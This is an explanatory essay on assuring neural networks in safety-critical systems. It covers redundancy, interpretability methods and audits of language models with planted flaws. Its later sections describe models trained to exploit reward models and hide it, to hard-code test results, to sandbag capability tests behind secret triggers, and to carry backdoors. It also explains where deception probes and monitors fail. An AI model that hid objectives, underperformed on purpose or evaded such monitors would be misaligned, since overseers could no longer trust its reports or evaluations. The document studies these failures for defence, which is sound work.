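Suppose a runway detector fails once in 10,000 approaches, and a monitor misses one detector failure in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both fail together once in 10 million approaches, which would meet the target for Level B. Now suppose that 2% of the detector's failures come from something that also defeats the monitor, such as glare in the camera they share. The rate becomes

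0.0001 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000021

or about 1 in 480,000, which is 21 times higher. Improving the monitor hardly helps. Even if it caught every one of the other failures, the rate would still be 20 times the target.

Ruling out such a shared cause by testing would take as many approaches as testing the detector and monitor together. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one detector failure in 1,000, the monitor must catch about 3,000 detector failures in a row. If the detector fails once in 10,000 approaches, that takes about 30 million approaches. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but only the kinds that its designers built into it.

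White-box analysis offers another route. The first taxiing study included a guard that checks the values of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers and rejects an image if they match a pattern associated with large errors. According to figures from Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet without the guard put the heading in the wrong band for 3,333 of 11,108 images. The guard rejected 1,143 of these, along with 840 images that the network had classified correctly. It therefore missed about two thirds of the heading errors, although its designers meant it to catch errors of more than 5 degrees or 1 metre, not wrong bands.

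The system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. If each picture has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of the others, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. The model treats successive pictures as independent, just as the redundancy calculation treats the detector and its monitor as independent. But pictures of the same stretch of taxiway, taken moments apart, are likely to fail together.

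Looking inside two networks can reveal reasons to expect shared failures. If the developers started both from the same pretrained weights, or both networks rely on the same painted markings, an assessor should not count them as independent. Finding that they work differently proves much less. Consider a second network with the neurons

k1 = max(0, x2 − x1)

k2 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

and the output 2·x1 − 1 + k1 + k2. A third neuron can carry x1 through unchanged. Apart from ties, k1 is on exactly when h1 in the original network is off, and k2 is on exactly when h2 is off. An inspector comparing activations would find the two networks to be opposites. Yet their outputs are equal for every input, so they break the limit of 0.9 in exactly the same places.

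When the inputs are simple, a verifier can treat the two networks as one and either find an input on which both fail or prove that there is none. This isn't possible for camera images, because no formula defines a failure. For those, a backup that uses a different sensor is still the better safeguard.

### Separate modules or one network for driving

Most of these methods need a point where one part passes a meaningful quantity to another. Rueß and Burton describe the usual design for automated vehicles, in which software senses the surroundings, plans and then acts. For emergency braking, the sensing stage passes on the position, outline and movement of each nearby object. They mention an exception, Nvidia's experimental driving system, which is end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns sensor data into control commands.

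An assessor can compare the list of objects with what was really on the road, a monitor can watch it, and engineers can use it to work out which errors the planner can tolerate. An assessor can still record which commands an end-to-end network gives in which situations, as with the table for TaxiNet. But if the car fails to brake for a cyclist, the record won't show whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist but estimated the speed wrongly.

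The case for a single network is that interfaces between modules lose information. A list of positions and outlines, for example, omits a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Modules can also interpret the same value differently. If the sensing module reports the distance to a truck's centre and the planner treats it as the distance to the nearest edge, both modules can pass their own tests and the car will still brake too late. Training modules separately can also optimize for the wrong goal. Training a module for accurate estimates penalizes harmless errors, like the two in the taxiing example, as much as dangerous ones, whereas end-to-end training can reward good driving directly.

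An assessor may be unable to recover modules from a network that developers trained as one piece. Daggitt and colleagues say that a neural controller "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". Lee and colleagues found one language network that split into modules to a limited degree, but no image classifier that did. Driving depends on vision, so for now these results favour building in the interfaces between modules from the start.

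Some researchers prefer to check a system's actions rather than the reasoning behind them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a powerful but unverified controller runs the system until a monitor finds that continuing would be unsafe. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on the powerful controller being correct, it applies equally to modular and end-to-end designs.

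Flight tests support the related idea that software can keep a vehicle within safety limits without anyone verifying how its controller makes decisions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on software in an F-16 fighter that adjusted a human pilot's commands as little as possible to keep the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and area. The software worked throughout the tests. But an aircraft can measure its acceleration and altitude with conventional instruments. A car's monitor has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes another neural network, and that network might fail in the same situations as the one it monitors.

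The monitor can allow for errors in its input. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker altered the camera images of a taxiing aircraft and steered it off the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway when a filter calculated all the positions it might really be in and chose commands accordingly. However, the images had only 128 pixels, and the attacker could change them only slightly.

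Developers could also train a single network to drive and to output a list of objects. That would give the assessor something to check without forcing all the information through a narrow interface. But the list supports a contract only if the steering depends on it. The network might list a cyclist correctly but base its steering on other information, and comparing the list with the road would not reveal this.

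## Finding out what the internal parts represent

To find out whether a driving network uses the objects it lists to steer, an analyst must work out what its activations represent and which of them affect the steering. Some safety engineers want to use this kind of analysis on neural networks in place of the tracing they apply to ordinary code.

### From lines of code to neurons and concepts

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) suggested that developers link each neuron to the feature that activates it, much as they must link each line of code to a requirement under existing standards. They also wanted proofs of safety properties in place of MC/DC, and checks on the training data, because the data serve as part of the specification.

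Cheng and colleagues tried this on networks that suggest how a car on a motorway should move, given 84 inputs such as its own speed and details of nearby vehicles. The proofs mostly worked. With another vehicle on the left, the highest leftward speed a network could suggest was between 0.47 and 2.1 metres a second for five networks trained on the same data. For a sixth, they could prove only that it never exceeded 3 metres a second. Linking neurons to features went less well, and they say current techniques can do it only in part.

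In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) moved from single neurons to concepts such as an eye or the digit 3. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety. Schwalbe and Schels, who both worked for the supplier Continental, argue that a safety case needs evidence that a network represents the concepts its task requires. For example, a network that reads speed limits has to tell digits apart. Engineers would list the concepts, write rules that connect them, check whether the network obeys the rules, and retrain it if it does not, a step called concept enforcement. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) gives the example rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle".

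### Checking that an eye belongs to a person

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid checked a similar rule, that heads and limbs belong to a person, on two ready-made object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Neither detector outputs body parts, so the researchers attached one probe each for the eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. A probe multiplies the activations at one position in one layer by a set of weights and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They trained only the probes, not the detectors.

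Each pixel then has a score a for "body part", from the probes, and a score b for "person", from the detector's normal output. One version of the rule gives an alarm of

a × (1 − b)

Where the eye probe gives 0.9, the alarm is 0.045 if the person score is 0.95 and 0.81 if the person score is 0.1. The check averages the alarm over squares 33 pixels wide, about the height of a typical head, and takes the highest average in the image.

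An image counted as faulty if the detector missed a person across at least half of such a square. The usual measure of such an alarm is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. The rule's AUC was 0.63 on Mask R-CNN and up to 0.70 on EfficientDet, a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Schwalbe and colleagues highlight a setting for EfficientDet that caught at least 98% of the faulty images, with at least 60% of its alarms correct. However, judging from their other scores, about 60% of the images were probably faulty for this detector, so flagging every image would have done about as well. At a stricter setting, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but they caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

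An alarm can mean either that the detector missed a person or that the probe reported an eye where there was none. The probes were not very precise. The area that the eye probe marked overlapped with the true area by 44% on Mask R-CNN and 34% on EfficientDet (the shared area divided by the total area of both), and the figures for wrists were 18% and 15%. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the detector missed no one, because the probes read the detector's own activations. If an early layer fails to pick up a pedestrian in the dark, the eye probe will probably miss the eyes too.

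The check was more useful for finding faults to repair. In the images that broke the rule most badly, the researchers found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN confused people with animals and puppets. A developer can respond to either finding by adding new training images.

Other engineers build a separate, readable model of the detector instead of reading its activations. Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assessment*, trained random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, to predict the output of the detector YOLOv5 from a few safety-relevant properties of the scene. The forests predicted the detector's confidence reliably only within certain limits, and errors in its bounding boxes only when those errors were small. Even an accurate model of this kind would describe the detector's behaviour without explaining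 how the detector produces it.

### What a probe can show

A probe that detects eyes from a network's activations shows that the activations contain information about eyes. Even this modest claim needs care, because a complicated probe can learn to calculate the answer itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, recommends using simple probes and a control. For the control, the analyst trains the same probe on random labels, then counts only the accuracy of the real probe above the control's accuracy.

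A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. The small network from the first section is a clear case. When both of its neurons are on, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 1, so a simple probe can recover x2 exactly:

x2 = (h2 − h1 + 1) / 2

For the input (0.9, 0.7), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.6, and the probe correctly gives 0.7. But x2 has no effect on the output here, as the first section showed. The probe would give an assessor perfect evidence that the network represents x2, but the assessor would be wrong to conclude that x2 affects the output.

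The weights of a simple probe also define a concept direction, which is a combination of changes to the activations that raises the concept's score. The analyst can then test how fast the output y changes along that direction. For x2, the direction lowers h1 and raises h2 by the same amount. Their effects on y cancel, so the rate is zero. For x1, the direction raises both neurons, and y rises too.

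In a large network, such a rate describes only very small changes, because larger ones may switch later neurons on or off. Analysts therefore also use a technique called steering, in which they add larger amounts of a concept direction to the activations and watch what the network does. Barez and colleagues report that steering often works less well on tasks that are related to the examples used to find the direction but differ from them.

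### Several features in one neuron

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes Cheng and colleagues' plan harder to carry out than if each neuron represented one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of activations for each feature.

Suppose that two neurons in the runway detector respond to three features as follows.

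| Feature in the image | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Runway edge | 1 | 0 |
| Hangar shadow | 0 | 1 |
| Painted runway number | 1 | 1 |

If the features seldom occur together, the next layer can distinguish them. A neuron that computes max(0, first + second − 1) is on for the number and off for an edge or a shadow alone. Occasionally, an edge and a shadow appear in the same image and produce the same activations as a number, so the next layer confuses them with one.

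Examining these neurons one by one will mislead an inspector. If the sample contains edges but no numbers, the first neuron will look like an edge detector, so the inspector will give it a label that is only partly true. No neuron will be labelled "number", even though the layer represents numbers. Switching off the first neuron to see whether the detector needs edges would also disturb the layer's representation of numbers. Coverage criteria that count neurons have the same problem, since a test with a painted number activates the "edge" neuron without testing any edge.

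Superposition remains a hypothesis for large networks. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Such neurons pose the same practical problem for the inspector whether or not superposition causes them.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to separate the mixed features without any labels. It copies the activations of one layer through a middle layer that usually has several times as many units, while a penalty keeps most of those units at zero. In the standard version, training minimises

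(error of the copy)² + λ × (sum of the middle units' activations)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each middle unit ideally ends up standing for one feature, and an analyst, or a language model, names it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

An SAE with three units, trained on the two neurons above, could learn the edge, the shadow and the number. But given an image with an edge and a shadow, it would activate the number unit instead of the other two, because its training rewards using fewer units. More generally, several sets of features may explain the same activations, and the training doesn't identify which set is right. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues.

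An SAE might still be useful if its features helped with practical work. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared probes that read SAE features with ordinary probes that read a language model's activations directly. They expected readable features to help most in harder settings, so they also tested the probes with few examples, unequal numbers of yes and no examples, wrong labels or changed conditions. On average, the SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these settings.

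An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues identified a possible reason by changing how much of each text the probes received.

| What the probes read | Share of tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Both read the last word or part of a word | 2.2% |
| The SAE probe reads the whole text, the ordinary probe only the end | 19.6% |
| Each may read either the whole text or only the end | 8.7% |

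More than half of the apparent gain in the second row disappeared when the ordinary probe got the same opportunity.

An SAE feature that appeared to stand for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label described only the examples that the analysts had looked at. This failure is especially relevant to safety because a feature labelled "runway" from daytime images could likewise fail to respond at night.

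Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training examples. Simple probes did better than SAEs and used little compute, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a wider shift at Google DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

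*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that these comparisons all concern concepts people already had in mind. A probe needs labelled examples of a named concept, whereas an SAE can find a concept that nobody thought of. Experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues give this defence some support. SAE features led them to notice that a grammar dataset had many wrong labels, and that a classifier could partly separate human-written from machine-written texts in another dataset by whether they ended in a full stop. Ordinary probes could also reveal both problems, but the researchers noticed them first with the SAE. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they acknowledge that a future form of SAE may be more useful than the present ones.

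Most of a safety case concerns hazards that engineers have already listed, and the evidence favours simple probes for these. An SAE is more promising for finding conditions to add to the test plan. For example, it might find a feature that responds to hangar shadows, which the simulated tests of the runway detector had left out. Engineers could then use ordinary tests to check whether shadows affect the detector, even if the SAE had split up the activations wrongly.

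### Circuits

Probes and SAEs describe the activations in one place, whereas a circuit is a set of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. In the standard example, a small language model given the sequence A B C A B predicts C. One part copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the first B. A second part, operating at the second B, detects this information at C and raises the score of C. When researchers disabled parts of the second kind, the models became worse at using such patterns.

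Few behaviours can be explained so neatly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Backup routes and unusual cases make up much of the rest, and a safety assessor needs to know about both.

Some researchers make circuits easier to read by replacing blocks of the network with sparse features. In one 18-layer language model, the full replacement predicted the same most likely next word as the original on only about half of the texts. Analysts can add corrections that make the two match exactly on a chosen text, but the corrections contain whatever the features failed to explain. Training the replacement can also take a lot of computing time, about 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a model with 9 billion parameters.

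Even a careful circuit analysis can be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024, and in 2025 a third group found that both explanations were incomplete. Since this happened with tiny networks and an exactly defined task, explanations of a detector that works on camera images seem likely to need similar revisions.

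### Removing and replacing activations

To test whether a network uses some information, an analyst can change that information inside the network and let the rest of the calculation run. In the small network, the sum h1 + h2 carries x1 and the difference h2 − h1 carries x2. For the input (0.9, 0.7), the activations are 0.2 and 0.6, and y is 0.8. If the analyst replaces the difference with its value from another input, (0.9, 0.5), and keeps the sum, the activations become 0.4 and 0.4, and y stays at 0.8. If the analyst instead keeps the original difference and takes the sum from (0.8, 0.7), the activations become 0.1 and 0.5, and y drops to 0.6. So the network uses x1 but not x2 here.

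Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input. Amnesic probing instead removes the information by finding the probe's direction and deleting whatever lies along it. Removing x1 this way would set the activations to −0.2 and 0.2, but these neurons can never output −0.2. A large network may behave oddly in such an impossible state, and the analyst could mistake the odd behaviour for evidence that the network uses the information. Patching avoids the problem in this example because some real input produces each patched state.

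A test of use also covers only the inputs that the analyst tries. At (0.5, 0.1), only h1 is on, so y equals x1 − x2 and x2 does matter. The claim that "the network ignores x2" would be correct only for inputs on which both neurons are on. In larger networks, a test may also find no effect because the same information reaches the output by a second route that the analyst left intact.

Barez and colleagues propose judging every claim about a network's internals on five dimensions. The table pairs each dimension with a failure it could reveal.

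| Dimension | What the analyst asks | A failure it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores given to the parts match the effect of changing them? | Highlighting parts of an image that do not affect the output |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | A replacement model that agrees with the original on half of the texts |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random start or a reworded input? | An SAE feature that disappears when the researchers train the SAE again |
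| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for this behaviour, and specific to it? | A probe that reads x2 where x2 has no effect |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the network? | A feature for Italian subjects with the label "names of researchers" |

The body-part check does reasonably well on the last dimension, because it revealed specific weaknesses in both detectors. It does not address causal validity, because the researchers showed that probes could locate eyes but never altered the information about eyes to see whether the detectors would stop finding people.

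Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for success still lack a firm basis and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in a large study. An SAE can also do well on some dimensions and badly on others. For example, it can be stable and easy to interpret while describing features that the network never uses.

### Networks built to be examined

Developers can avoid some of this investigation by restricting the network before they train it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from that list alone. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include a head, two legs and an upright posture. This design ensures that the concepts people can read from the model are the ones it uses to decide. But the model loses any useful information that the list omits, just as a modular car can lose the pedestrian's glance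 over the shoulder. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, instead use a concept bottleneck as a separate check on whether another network's detections are plausible. The main detector can still use everything in the image, but the check does not examine its reasoning.

Another approach is to remove most of the connections. In 2026 experiments described by Barez and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights, in some cases more than 99%, are exactly zero. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. The model kept a behaviour when the researchers disabled everything outside its circuit, but lost it when they disabled the circuit.

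These networks perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and the gap widens as developers remove more weights. A larger sparse network can recover some of the performance and still have smaller circuits, but training it takes much more computing. The approach also becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. That rules out current language models, but some of the photograph classifiers in the verification competition were well below that size. Safety-related components may therefore be small enough for this method, although the experiments so far have used text, not camera images.

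Restricting one part of a network can move the problem elsewhere. In an earlier design called SoLU, strongly active neurons suppressed the others, and more neurons came to represent a single concept each. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of other features at low strength, and the next step of the calculation amplified them again. An inspector who looked only at the strong neurons would have missed these mixtures. A concept bottleneck could have a similar weakness if its scores can take any value between 0 and 1, because small differences in the score for "head" could carry information about something else.

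### Claims for a safety case

At most, feature analysis can support narrow claims about tested inputs. Suppose the developers of the runway detector want to argue that it finds runways by their edges and not by the hangars beside them. A probe could show that a layer contains the positions of the edges. Patching could then show that, on a stated set of images, moving the edges in the activations moves the estimated corners, while swapping the hangars does not. This would be good evidence that the detector had learned something sensible from its training data, and a reason to expect it to work at a new airport with different hangars. The developers could check that expectation with a modest number of ordinary tests.

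Claims that a feature is absent are much weaker. Barez and colleagues advise analysts to state how much they examined, so analysts should report that they found no feature for hangar shadows among the thousand they studied, not that the detector has no such feature. In an extreme case, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that even someone with all the weights may be unable to detect.

Feature analysis also doesn't produce a failure rate, and nobody has shown how much a successful patching experiment should raise an assessor's confidence in a given failure rate. A monitor based on probes is easier to fit into a safety case, because testers can count how many failures it catches without establishing what its probes measure. They would need to test the monitor and detector together, under the conditions expected in use, because both depend on the same activations.

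## Experiments with planted flaws

To count how many failures a monitor catches, testers need known failures, which they can plant. One team puts a flaw into a network. Another team, which doesn't know the flaw, searches for it with a fixed set of tools and a time limit, and the organisers decide beforehand what will count as finding it. For the runway detector, the first team might train ten copies and make three of them miss the runway whenever a hangar's shadow falls across it. If searchers who can inspect the weights pick out those three more reliably than searchers who have only a simulator, inspecting the weights has helped.

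The batch needs some networks without planted flaws, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by calling every network flawed. The teams being compared should also differ in only one kind of access, because if they differ in several, nobody can tell which one explains a difference in their results. The best-known experiment did not meet the second condition.

### A hidden objective and four teams

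Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and reward models make systematic mistakes. In 2025, Marks and colleagues taught a language model about these mistakes, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four detected the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model.

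*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this result as evidence for looking inside networks. It contrasts the teams that had interpretability tools with a team "denied data access". But the losing team had neither the tools nor the data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The data may well have mattered more. Some of the training documents described the reward models' mistakes, so a team could have come close to the answer by searching for the right words. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed one team with the weights but no data and another with the data but no weights.

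### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which the investigator never saw the training data. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and trained each version to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that showed it and in others with documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

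An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, searched each target model for the planted behaviour. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the search succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent searched each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 searches.

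| Extra tool | Uses the activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

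The three best tools used only outputs. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

The five white-box tools helped in one setting, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 searches by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With either of two output-only tools, it found this in 15.

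These results also bear on the question that Marks and colleagues left open. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in 86.6% of searches on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, probably because the models reproduced something like their training documents. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. In this experiment, seeing the training data indirectly seems to have helped more than access to the activations.

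The white-box tools performed poorly partly because of the investigator agent. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. When steered towards honesty, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better. They included no models without planted flaws, so the experiment measures how often the agent finds a planted flaw but not how often it raises a false alarm on a sound model.

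### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games organised at the UK AI Security Institute in which false alarms decided the outcome. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model that deliberately did badly on them would look safer than it is. One team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two underperformed on some tests but did better when the input contained a secret trigger, which proved that they had the ability. The other three had no such flaw, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

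A second team of the same size tried to tell them apart. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of underperformance of at least 90% to both flawed models and at most 50% to each sound one.

| Model | Underperforming? | Probability after 160 hours | Probability after training was allowed |
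|---|---|---|---|
| Did badly on most tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Did badly on one computer-security test | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Overused double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Sometimes switched language | No | 91% | 49% |
| Small model padded to look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

The searchers got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. With so few models, this is weak evidence about any method's success rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities because of the rule for winning.

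Most of the wrong answers in the first phase came from black-box methods. The model that did badly on most tests made the same sort of errors as a genuinely weaker model, so its transcripts did not look suspicious. The padded model really was weak, but the team found its failures suspicious because they expected more of a model that size. Changing the prompt raised the scores of sound models about as much as those of flawed ones.

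Probes for deception did better. They gave clearly raised scores for one of the two models with planted flaws, the one that did badly on most tests, and no other model's scores were raised as consistently. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team could not correct for this. On the other flawed model, the probes failed a check the team had prepared, so the team rightly ignored them. It ultimately did not trust the probes enough to act on their one correct warning. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on the two flawed models and found active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These features are weak evidence of a planted flaw, because on the same tests the most active feature in the original, sound model was about refusing unethical requests.

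The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from a test and then rerun the test. This sharply raised the scores of the model that did badly on most tests, and the team changed its mind about that model. Later analysis showed that the same step would have raised the other flawed model's score on the security test by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it. Sound models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on hard science questions, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had a planted flaw.

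An assessor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof. Training on a single example restored the full performance of both flawed models, whether or not anyone could have identified them beforehand. The assessor must be able to change the weights but doesn't have to interpret them, because the evidence is an ordinary test score.

Results also depended on how hard the first team tried. In a practice game with simpler models and only 40 person-hours of work, black-box methods identified one of the two models with planted flaws, raised moderate suspicion of the other and produced no false alarms.

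### Probes for deception in new settings

The probes in these games followed a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers told a language model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations as it made simple statements, and trained a probe to tell the two roles apart. They then tested the probe on scenarios written to draw out deception, such as concealing insider trading or doing badly on purpose in a safety test. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

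Even at these rates, most of the monitor's alarms would be false if deception is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. The false-alarm rate also came from ordinary chat, and the games showed that text full of double negatives can produce many more false alarms.

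Later studies found that the performance does not carry over reliably. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), such probes failed even in straightforward cases. The wording of the instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that existing detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. A monitor that reads activations would be most useful in those cases.

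*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUC can still miss many deceptive cases when false alarms must be rare. Its probe for falsified statements reached an AUC of 0.979, within the range of the original study, but caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. An AUC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that would trigger far too often to be usable. In an unusual set-up, the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed conversations that Gemini had produced. The probe therefore picked up something about the text, not about what was going on inside Gemini.

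All these tests use deception that researchers prompted, trained into the models or labelled themselves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own aim. The paper accepts that probes trained on simpler lies might also detect strategic deception. But a developer would need evidence of this before doing something as costly as pausing a release because a detector raised an alarm.

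### Hidden triggers in image and text networks

The largest set of experiments with planted flaws comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds of testing that began in 2020. The organisers trained many networks and planted triggers in some, such as a small patch in an image or a particular phrase in a text. Research teams wrote programs to detect the altered networks, and the American standards institute NIST ran these programs on networks the teams had never seen. Each batch included clean networks, so the scores account for false alarms.

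The teams mostly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the network give the same wrong answer for many of them. If such a change exists, the network is suspect. The table gives the best AUC for trigger inversion.

| Networks | Year | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
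| Image classifiers, four rounds | 2020–2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative texts, two rounds | 2021 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Networks for several text tasks, including finding names and answering questions, three rounds | 2021–2022 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, two rounds | 2022–2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, a later round | 2022 | 0.86 |
| Language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

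These scores are good, but they come only from rounds in which the method performed acceptably, a little over half of the total. Weight analysis was quicker but became less effective as networks grew. On the image classifiers of the later round, one team's analysis of the weights alone had an AUC of 0.68. When the team instead analysed gradients on inputs that contained suspected triggers, the AUC was 0.90. On the object detectors of 2023, the gradient method scored 0.51, no better than guessing. For that round the team also used the detectors' outputs, recording which objects were confused with which on inputs that contained suspected triggers, and this scored 0.76.

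One of the four perfect scores on language models also came from outputs alone. The winning program, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. When a developer has trained a model to give one fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks how confidently the model continues. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and its developers also ran it on three closed commercial models. Across 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods.

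The four detectors got their perfect scores in a round where every trigger worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran them on altered models with less reliable triggers, the worst fell to roughly chance. This test used only 12 models, and a similar change in an earlier round on question answering lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Less reliable triggers still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need it to work every time.

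Linear probes could also detect when a trigger was active. In the first 40 models the evaluators examined, the best layer's probe had an average AUC of 0.935. But training such a probe requires examples that contain the trigger, so probes cannot find an unknown trigger.

An engineer can find a trigger without understanding it. In a 2024 competition, researchers from the programme used a white-box tool to turn recovered triggers into pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. They were right 92% of the time for a clownfish and 88% for a sandwich, but only 3% for an apple. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

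### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

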